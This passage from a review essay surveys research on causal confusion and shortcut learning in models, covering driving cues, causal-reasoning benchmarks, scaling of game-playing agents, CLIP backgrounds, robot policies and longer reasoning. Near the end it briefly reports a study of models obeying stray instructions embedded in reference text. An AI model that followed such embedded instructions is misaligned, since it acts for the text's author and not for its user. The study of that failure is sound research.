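A model with a perfect understanding of the program would make the same guesses. At ρ = 0.9, such a guess about a new person from the same population would be right at least 90% of the time. The models' mistake was to state their guesses as facts. In the real world, surnames and birthplaces are correlated for other reasons, such as where a family comes from, but a model could give the same overconfident answer without any false belief about what causes what.

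#### Associations in real text

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using short factual questions. Since they could not set ρ, they measured how often the names and terms in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When the overlap was greater, the models were more confident and answered more consistently. In two open models, false answers were also harder to detect, and most detection methods did barely better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap.

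One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

This is consistent with a model falling back on an association when it cannot recall a fact. But nobody changed the association to see whether the answer would change, and questions with closely linked terms may also differ from other questions in other ways. So the finding is a reason to suspect that the mechanism from the invented population also operates in large models, but the cause is much less certain than it was in that population.

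### Whether a sentence pattern is a causal matter

Relying on a sentence pattern to answer a question is causal confusion. People decide what they want to know and then choose words to ask it. Patterns and correct answers can be correlated because both depend on what the person wants to know. Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the correct answer unchanged (Paris is in France however the question is phrased), so P(correct answer | do(pattern)) is the same for every pattern. A model whose answer changes under such rewording is relying on a non-causal feature.

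This makes it causal confusion only in the weakest sense. The model has not mistaken an association for the effect of an action, as the ice-cream seller would by giving away shorts, or produced a false claim about causes. Learning more about how the world works would not help it. The previous-action marker is a clearer case of causal confusion, because the marker results from acting and the network uses it to decide how to act.

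Even in the weak sense, Shaib and colleagues' main experiment is not a clean test, because their neutral sentences never state which relation they are about. In one example, they put Catalonia into a pattern that the training data had used to state what kind of thing something is. They expected "Spain", but the model answered "province". Someone who had studied the training data might well have given the same kind of answer, since only the pattern indicated which relation was meant. Changing the pattern therefore changed the question, as far as the training data defined it. A cleaner experiment would state the relation in words, as in "the country that contains Catalonia", and vary only the pattern around it.

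Wang and colleagues came closer to this by linking question templates to one attribute, such as profession, during fine-tuning. As the link became stronger, the models answered fewer questions correctly about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. In the refusal training, the linked templates appeared only in questions about unknown people. The models may therefore have learned to refuse based on the template instead of the unfamiliar name, and then failed to refuse when the template changed.

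### From planted cues to ordinary text

De Haan and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence here that causal confusion alone can cause failure. The same network, trained on the same recordings, came close to the expert's performance without the marker but fell short with it, so a lack of ability cannot explain the result. Wen and colleagues add that suppressing a cue can restore some of the lost performance even when the cue is mixed with information the task requires.

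These experiments do not measure how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, because the experimenters chose how strong the cues would be. The marker in de Haan and colleagues' experiments was an exact record of the previous action. Each relation in Shaib and colleagues' data had a single pattern, and the patterns had little in common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of real restaurant reviews, filtered to keep only positive reviews that mention ambience and negative reviews that do not. None of its 4,038 training examples contradicts the cue, whereas the web has plenty of negative reviews that mention ambience.

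Ordinary text also contains far more cues than anyone has planted, and some of them may have few counterexamples. Measuring the effect of these cues would require finding them in a large model's pretraining data, changing how often they occur, and retraining the model. The experiments with planted cues changed the training data only for small models and simulated robots, or during further training of existing models.

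## Whether a model can learn about causes from passive data

Models can learn to rely on non-causal features, but this doesn't show how much they need to know about causes to act well. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of interventions. It measures decisions by regret, the average score of the best possible policy minus the agent's average score.

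The proof uses local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. For example, the rule might set the variable to one value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. The proof also uses mixtures, which are random choices between such interventions with known probabilities. The agent knows which mixture is in force but cannot practise under it.

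### Recovering a causal model from choices

Suppose an agent in the sunnier of the two ice-cream towns bets on whether the next person will buy ice cream, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shorts have no effect on purchases, so if the mayor makes everyone wear them, the chance of a purchase is still 0.575. Now suppose the mayor makes everyone wear shorts and also closes the ice-cream shop with probability 1 − q. The chance of a purchase is then 0.575q. The best bet changes from "no purchase" to "purchase" when this chance passes one half, at q = 0.5/0.575 ≈ 0.87.

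An observer who knows the scoring rule but nothing about the town can offer the agent this bet at many values of q and find the value at which its choice changes. Dividing 0.5 by that value gives P(Y | do(X=1)), which is 0.575. Doing the same with trousers also gives 0.575, so the observer can conclude that clothes do not affect purchases.

An agent that treats the association as causal expects a chance of 0.835 when people have to wear shorts and 0.315 when they have to wear trousers. In the shorts case, it switches to "purchase" at q = 0.60, so it bets wrongly for every q between 0.60 and 0.87, with a regret of up to 0.31. In the trousers case, it never switches, and its regret is 0.15 if the shop is certain to stay open.

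The observer's error is small when the agent's regret is low. If the agent's regret never exceeds 0.05, its choice can change only between q = 0.83 and q = 0.91, so the observer's estimate must be between 0.548 and 0.605. Richens and Everitt prove that in general the worst-case error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. With enough kinds of intervention, the method recovers the causal links among all the variables that affect the score, including variables the agent cannot see. If the agent has some regret, the method may miss weak links, because ignoring them adds little to the agent's regret.

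### What follows for a confused model

If a model's choices do not reflect the real causal links, it must have high regret under at least one of the interventions that the theorem covers, but that intervention may never occur in use. When the mayor makes everyone wear shorts and leaves the shop open, the confused agent's bet on a purchase is still correct, because 0.835 and 0.575 are both above one half. If the mayor never does anything else, the agent's bets will not reveal its confusion.

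The theorem requires an agent to make good decisions under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than anyone could expect of a real model. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would need to know only some of the causal links. They also exclude a few finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. Such a variable never changes the best choice, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

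A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Betting and classifying images meet this condition, but driving a car and giving away free shorts do not. Richens and Everitt think the proof could be extended, but it currently does not cover the situations that matter most to Kirk and Krueger's argument, in which a model's actions change what happens next.

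The theorem implies that the limits of a dataset also limit a model's competence. The records of shorts and ice cream fit both a town where the weather drives purchases and one where shorts do, so a model trained only on them has to bet the same way in both. Suppose the mayor makes everyone wear trousers. The chance of a purchase is then 0.575 in the weather town and 0.315 in the shorts town. Betting on a purchase has a regret of 0.37 in the shorts town, and betting against one has a regret of 0.15 in the weather town. No training method can avoid regret in both towns. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. They add that even unlabelled data from the changed conditions can help. For example, if someone changes Y and the distribution of X changes too, then Y affects X.

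### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change the environment but assume that it can observe everything relevant. They consider goals that consist of up to n steps in order, and an agent whose chance of reaching any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

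√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.105 with 51 steps and 0.033 with 501.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting a certain result more than 30 times when it repeats an action 100 times, or getting that result 30 times or fewer. A competent agent will attempt whichever is more likely, so varying the threshold shows roughly how likely the result is. Richens and colleagues prove that this approach fails for agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action, because such agents can choose perfectly without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

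They also tested a version of the method on agents trained on recorded random actions in a simulated environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. If two features of the environment change at the same time, an agent can plan well by knowing how they change together after each action. It doesn't need to know which one affects the other unless something outside the system changes one of them. The sequel also has little bearing on missing causes, because it assumes that nothing relevant is hidden.

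Both theorems describe what a competent agent must have learned, but they do not show that an agent can learn it through passive training. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, no matter how much it would benefit from one.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether passive training could teach an agent to find causes for itself. They used systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effect on the others. The expert then received a variable to maximise and used the results to choose the best single intervention. The agent learned from the expert by behaviour cloning, so it never acted during training.

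In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. This left 1,277 possible patterns of links. After training, the agent ran its own experiments in systems where E depended mainly on D, and then had to maximise E. In the hardest version, D was the best variable to change, which had never been the case in training when E was the target. The network's design did not make it treat the five variables alike, so it had to learn from the data that any of them might affect any other. Its reward was close to the best possible.

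Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's final choices with four simpler strategies:

- repeat the experiment that gave the target its highest value
- choose the variable whose experiment changed the target most, reversing the direction if the target went down
- choose the variable with the steepest regression slope against the target
- do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The agent matched the expert more closely than it matched any of these. The last two comparisons are most relevant to causal confusion, because an agent following either of the first two strategies would still rely on the results of interventions.

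The agent needed to run its own experiments, and did much worse when it could only observe the system before choosing or had to choose immediately. When it was trained on 428 patterns of links instead of 1,277, it did less well on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

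#### The role of explanations

In a harder task, an agent saw pictures of objects and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward in that episode. It could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one respect, then pick up that object to see whether doing so earned a reward. Agents learned this more easily if they also had to predict explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape determined the reward and that the object was uniquely square.

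Explanations also helped when agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In one dataset, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, while those trained to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Because the agents followed whichever feature the explanations mentioned, mistaken explanations would presumably have taught them to follow the wrong one.

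Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example episodes, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could solve episodes in which the third feature determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

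This was a fairly easy test of experimentation because the examples always tried colour, then shape, then texture. Chinchilla could copy the experiments and only had to interpret the results. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, and texture never determined the reward in them, no example tested texture. Chinchilla then did far worse on episodes where texture mattered.

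#### Passive data and observational data

Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer Judea Pearl, who wrote that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever that property is. They reply that passive data are not always observational. A scientific paper describes what happened when someone intervened, and its data are still interventional when somebody else reads them. If the ice-cream records included days when the mayor made everyone wear shorts, and marked them as such, ERM could learn the correct figure of 0.575 for those days.

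The expert in these experiments also had no private information. The record included what it learned from each experiment, so the agent could learn to base its choices on the same results. In the example of the prize and the frog, by contrast, the records left out what the expert knew.

Much of Kirk and Krueger's argument still holds. A model cannot run an experiment if it has to advise the ice-cream seller from the old records alone or answer a user immediately. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had a phase set aside for experimenting, so they did not have to notice that they were missing information. They also learned only from careful experiments on small systems, whereas ordinary text mixes experiments with observations and often leaves out what the writer knew. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust causal strategies, and they still regard confounding as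 a challenge for passive learners.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits look like a favourable case for learning causes from passive data, because one short law governs all of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions in systems it had not seen.

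Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, its predictions gave the correct law for every sample.

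This comparison favours the second model. The simulated planets are so light that their masses barely affect their orbits, so the transformer could hardly have inferred the masses from the orbits. But missing masses don't explain all the results. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which do affect the motion, and the resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

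A more general test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the original model separately on 100 small datasets. Each dataset assigned numbers to orbits using a different simple function of masses, positions and velocities. If the model had organised its knowledge around those quantities, the fine-tuned versions should have given similar answers for orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. They often did not, and they often gave similar answers for orbits that had little in common.

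#### Learning only what the next prediction needs

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on records of games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on new tasks that depended only on the board position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same position, compared with 0.708 for a transformer with no training on Othello games. For telling different positions apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. The other four types improved on the first measure after training on games but got worse on the second.

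When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a position with the right set of legal moves. The model seems to have tracked only as much about the board as was needed to predict the next move.

Richens and Everitt cite a more encouraging experiment on the same game. Other researchers altered a network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. Both findings can be true if the network uses a board representation that contains enough to choose legal moves and not much more.

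The orbit results are weak evidence of causal confusion. The model failed at a new task, but nobody tested whether its original predictions depended on a misleading cue. Kepler's geometric rules are enough to predict an orbit without knowing the force. The training data also contained no interventions, such as a change in the sun's mass partway through an orbit, that would have caused larger errors in a model without Newton's law. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that networks will find the true causes because these give the most compact description of the data. One short law had produced 20 billion tokens of training data, and this network did not find it. A larger network might. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier team recovered the law from orbital data by building Newton's laws of motion into its network.

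### Asking models about causes

Language models have an advantage over the orbit model because the text they learn from states Newton's law and describes many other causal relationships. The simplest way to test what they have learned is to ask them causal questions, but a model can answer correctly because the wording is familiar from its training text.

In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) designed questions to prevent this. They wrote pairs of questions about the same three events, with similar wording but opposite answers. For example, increased umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams, but the monsoon season increases both. They put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test. Other pairs used the same sentence patterns with the answers reversed, so the pattern alone did not reveal the answer.

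The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, in three ways. The first version learned only the answers, and the second also learned to write out reasoning steps. For the third, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce these steps, so that it would rely less on writing them out. They also trained versions with an irrelevant passage before the reasoning.

| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
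|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Internalised reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Written reasoning, irrelevant passage | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Internalised reasoning, irrelevant passage | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the second row to reliance on similar wording. But a model that gave each test question the answer to the matching training question would be wrong almost every time. The fine-tuned model was right slightly more than half the time, about as often as without fine-tuning, so it had probably learned very little from the training answers.

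The reasoning steps helped much more, but they come close to stating the answer. One of them is that there is no directed causal path from X to Y. The questions do not describe the causal links, so the model still has to know that monsoons increase umbrella sales. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by an average of 16.1 percentage points with written reasoning and 9.2 with internalised reasoning. Wang and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign of greater reliance on wording. A distracting passage could also disrupt sound reasoning, so the larger drop is only weak evidence of this reliance.

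#### Questions written by a program

A benchmark can also avoid repeated questions by generating new ones. CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that describe a set of causal links and give some probabilities, and calculates the answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that CLADDER's questions follow patterns that a model can learn without learning to reason about causes.

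Many of the questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment, and ask whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities gives the expected answer almost every time, even though the same comparison can mislead when an association isn't causal. A model that mistakes an association for an effect will therefore usually be marked correct on these questions.

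A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, answered 87% of the questions correctly after training on their surface features. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before fine-tuning, and all four scored above 94% after 16,000 examples.

They then removed information from the questions given to five frontier models. Deleting the description of the causal links and the background lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities needed for the calculation lowered it further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Some models were also sensitive to trivial changes. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from 100% correct to about 0%. On an almost identical question, it was right only 8% of the time even with the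 original wording.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. Newer models score higher, but they also tend to be larger and better at reasoning, so the trend alone doesn't show whether exposure or ability is responsible. A model may also stay above chance without the probabilities because it can guess the effect of a familiar treatment from general knowledge. Above-chance scores without the causal links are harder to explain without exposure when a question depends on those links, but the shortcut described above shows that many of CLADDER's questions do not.

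On another test, CounterBench, frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. The patterns the random forest learned from CLADDER carried over to similar questions, but the frontier models' success did not, so the frontier models were probably not using the same patterns on CLADDER. Clarke and colleagues do not identify what the frontier models used instead.

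#### Correct answers and causal reliance

Even a model that reasons perfectly about such questions may rely on non-causal features elsewhere. When a question lists the causal links and asks about an intervention, it is clear what kind of reasoning to use. To plan next week's ice-cream stock, a model has to notice without being prompted that causes matter, recall or infer the relevant ones, and base its plan on them. It can fail at any of these steps and still score well on causal questions, just as some of the best models at answering questions in the ACED benchmark were poor at repairing simulated systems. Tests of everyday decisions, with no hint in the prompt that causes matter, come closer to measuring what a model relies on.

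A yes-or-no answer also reveals little about the probabilities behind it. A model can answer that shorts do not cause ice-cream sales because its training text often repeats that correlation is not causation. The bets in the ice-cream town would be harder to pass this way. A model that bet according to this answer, with an accurate estimate of how often people in the town bought ice cream, would change its bet at q = 0.87. If it changed at 0.60, it would be betting as if shorts caused ice-cream sales, regardless of its answer.

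## Whether larger models and datasets reduce causal confusion

Kirk and Krueger argued that more data of the same kind would not fix causal confusion, but they left open whether larger models were less confused. In theory, scale should help mainly when the data include the real cause or good clues to it. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment with planted sentence patterns, using larger models did not help.

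Yue, Salia and colleagues tested the question most directly in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), training models of four sizes to imitate people playing video games. On the study's web page, Yue and colleagues call scale a "practical, robust solution" to the causal problems of such agents.

### A small network that learns to brake

They began with a miniature of the braking problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three inputs of random noise. It outputs a probability of braking. The training data come from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, and obstacles last for several steps, so the light usually agrees with the right action. The researchers scored each network by

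c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that gives these two cases probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 4.6. One that follows the light scores −4.6, and a perfect one scores infinity. Every network with a non-linear layer came close to the right policy, and those with more layers did so sooner. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task.

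The linear result is odd, because the task is almost the same as the two-feature example from Nagarajan and colleagues, in which the cause's weight kept growing while the cue's levelled off. If the features take the values +1 and −1, c is the difference between those two weights. The formula for that example gives a c of 0.1 after training time 1, 2.4 after 100 and 6.9 after 10,000 when the cue is right 95% of the time. A linear network should therefore improve, though slowly. The lack of progress is probably due to the learning rate or the length of the run, not a limit on what a linear network can learn.

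The two cases in the formula also occur in the training data, because each obstacle appears one step before the light comes on and disappears one step before it goes off. A high c therefore means that the network has fitted these rare steps. This is a real gain, since the light does not match the obstacle on these steps, but it involves no new conditions or missing causes.

### Eight thousand hours of play

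For the full-scale study, experienced players recorded more than 8,300 hours of play in over 40 games, at 20 frames a second. The models predict the next key presses and mouse movements from recent frames and the player's previous actions. Including those actions made the play more human-like, because people often hold a key for several seconds, but it also made the copying that Wen and colleagues had described more likely.

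Yue and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a fixed set of about 500 million frames. The largest model's error on held-out recordings closely followed 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336, where D is the number of training frames, so each doubling of the data removed about 15% of the error above 1.111. A lower error on recordings does not show that a model has stopped copying, so they devised a causality score:

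score = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_{b,c}, a_{b,c}) ‖ f(õ_{b,c}, a_{b,c}) )

Here f is the model's set of probabilities for the next action, o is the frames, and a is the past actions. õ is a copy of o in which each frame had a 50% chance of being replaced by one from another scene in the same game. The sum runs over 32 recordings (b), each split into ten segments (c). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q, Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q are identical, so a model that only copied past actions would score zero.

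The researchers compared the models at the point in training where each had its lowest held-out error. The score generally rose with both model size and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

#### What the causality score leaves out

This is good evidence that the larger models relied more on the screen, but weaker evidence that they relied on the right things there. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the dashboard light appears in the image, so a network that braked whenever it saw the light could score well.

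The score also rises when a model merely becomes more confident. Suppose a model gives a key press a probability of 0.9 with the real frames and 0.5 with the swapped ones. The divergence is 0.37. If further training raises the probability with the real frames to 0.99 and the other stays at 0.5, the divergence becomes 0.64, even if the model still responds to the same parts of the picture. This may be why the score kept rising after models had begun to overfit. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million.

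Actual play is a better test, and there the gains from size were uneven:

| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap, seconds | Shooting game, hits made minus hits taken | Errors per 100 seconds, DOOM and Quake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 20 | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 9 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

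The last column shows the average number of faults, such as hitting walls and missing targets, that evaluators counted in 18 runs without knowing which model was playing. The largest model made the fewest faults. In the shooting game, the models' average scores differ by much less than the spread between runs. All four games were in the training data, so these results do not show how the models would perform in a new game.

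The table also complicates the comparison with the braking network, where depth made the difference. The 600-million-parameter model has the fewest layers of the four, yet it made fewer errors than the 300-million-parameter model, which has more than twice as many layers. Because depth does not increase with size here, the study cannot show that depth was responsible for the reduction in errors.

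An action decoder and human corrections may also have reduced copying. The decoder is a small separate network that turns the main model's output into key presses and mouse movements. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced causal confusion when they had little data and no decoder, and much less after they added the decoder and more data. They also had a person watch a trained model play and take over when it got stuck, then trained on the person's corrections. These made up less than 1% of the data, but they show what to do in situations created by the model's own mistakes, which purely passive recordings lack. The scaling comparison does not separate the effect of these corrections from that of ordinary recordings.

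Adding more data of a different kind did little to improve play. Yue and colleagues used a model that guessed players' actions to label a collection of public gameplay videos about ten times as large as their own dataset, then pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on the labelled videos. The pretrained model's held-out error fell substantially, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play. The researchers suspect that unrelated videos taught it movements that looked out of place.

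A test in a Quake maze is closer to the problem of missing causes. The player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and the recordings do not include players' reasons for pressing them. The largest model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without instructions and in about 80% when instructed to press the red button. Part of the difficulty was that many players had pressed the buttons while turning, which made the action easy to miss. Even so, the instruction made a far larger difference than anything in the table.

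### Animals against unusual backgrounds

CLIP models, which match images with captions, come in a wider range of sizes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background, such as snow or grass for polar bears. To find backgrounds that affected accuracy, they kept the animals for which one small CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The table shows some of their results for other models tested on the same pictures. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the error rate on unusual backgrounds divided by the error rate on usual ones.

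| Model | Training images | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop, points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/16) | 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.78 |
| Small | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 |
| Small | 1 billion, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.82 |
| Medium (ViT-L/14) | 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.92 |
| Medium | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.90 |
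| Medium | 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 |

The drop roughly halves from the small model to the largest when both are trained on the same two billion images. Increasing the training set from 400 million images to two billion reduced the drop only slightly, and even that reduction may be inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using a model trained on the 400-million set. Careful filtering of the training images helped more than adding images did.

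The last column shows less benefit from size. Larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of background, but every model made nearly twice as many errors on unusual backgrounds as on usual ones, and the ratio is no lower for the largest model than for the small ones. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they adjust for accuracy on the usual backgrounds, so whether size appears to help depends partly on how one makes the adjustment. *From What to How* (2025) is similarly ambiguous, since it finds that larger CLIP models are better at telling real members of a class from misleading images, but also better at telling them from images of unrelated classes.

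The unusual photographs may also be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey, which should have eliminated the drop if the background were its only cause. The drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 in a medium-sized CLIP model, but only from 17.0 to 15.2 in a variant of CLIP that received the animal's outline and could still see the background. The first result suggests that the background caused a little under half of the drop. A larger model could therefore reduce the drop by recognising difficult animals better, while relying on backgrounds as much as before.

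### Robots trained on pooled data

Combining datasets can create a misleading correlation that none of them contained. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from separately collected datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three models instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the pool.

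Suppose one laboratory films from the left and records only tasks with cups, while another films from the right and records only tasks with spoons. Within each laboratory, the camera angle is unrelated to the task, but in the pooled data it predicts which kind of task the robot should do. This happens because the laboratory is a confounder that determines both the camera angle and the kind of task.

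Xing and colleagues measure the link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two datasets of equal weight, with no camera angles or tasks in common, it equals 4/(4 + C), where C is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. With a single angle and a single task in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the figure falls to one third. The number of recordings does not appear in the formula, so more of the same would not weaken the link. (Even at one third, the angle still reveals which laboratory made the recording. To remove that clue, the datasets have to share angles.)

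The problem also appeared on a real robot arm controlled by π0, a model already pretrained on large robot datasets. Researchers fine-tuned it on one task filmed from one angle and a second task filmed from another, then swapped the angles. The model succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the task it had learned from that angle, so large-scale pretraining had not prevented the shortcut. The researchers then added recordings of a third object, filmed from both angles, to break the correlation between angle and task. Success rose to 75%, and the model stopped doing the wrong task.

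Greater variety in the training data is not enough by itself. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. One model's success rate on new combinations of angle and task fell to zero, because the angle now identified the exact task. The study shows that such models can ignore an instruction in favour of the scene, but it does not establish which correlations they learn from the full million recordings.

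Later work suggests that the starting model also matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) compares robot models built on different vision-language models and finds that some learn visual shortcuts much more readily than others. The shortcut cues entered the early layers of every model, but some models used the instruction to correct for them in later layers. According to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), which describes a method for hiding irrelevant parts of the image, robotics researchers have only recently begun to pay attention to shortcut learning.

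### Longer reasoning

Developers can also scale how much a model reasons before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning sometimes made models worse. One task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its error grew.

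The pattern varied across models. When prompted to reason more, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend. Showing a model eight or sixteen other students with their grades largely corrected the problem. The failure therefore looks more like missing information than causal confusion. Sleep and stress plausibly affect grades, and without examples the model had to guess how much they mattered among these students.

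A second task gives better evidence of a misleading cue. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Adding irrelevant sentences left the correct answer unchanged but made OpenAI's o3 more accurate, so the model was responding to the framing. The added sentences apparently disguised the familiar puzzle.

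Some of the largest declines are harder to interpret. On simple counting questions with five distracting sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the question, so length and error would be correlated even if the extra reasoning did no harm. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, which is closer to an intervention, R1 did not show this decline.

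Newer studies still find that longer reasoning harms some kinds of models, but not all. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to questions from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the text was written to resemble the question, and to 70.8 when it was a random document. gpt-oss-120b lost less, falling from 72.0 to 50.2, so a better score on clean questions does not guarantee more robustness. With distracting text, accuracy also fell as reasoning grew longer.

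*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models obey stray instructions inside a reference text. Without reasoning, larger Qwen3 models were less robust than smaller ones. Reasoning hurt models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but it helped larger ones that use only part of their network for each token. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that longer reasoning does not consistently help state-of-the-art reasoning models. In most of these failures, the model gets distracted or follows an instruction it should ignore, and nobody has traced them to a correlation in the training data.

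### What frontier results imply for the scaling claim

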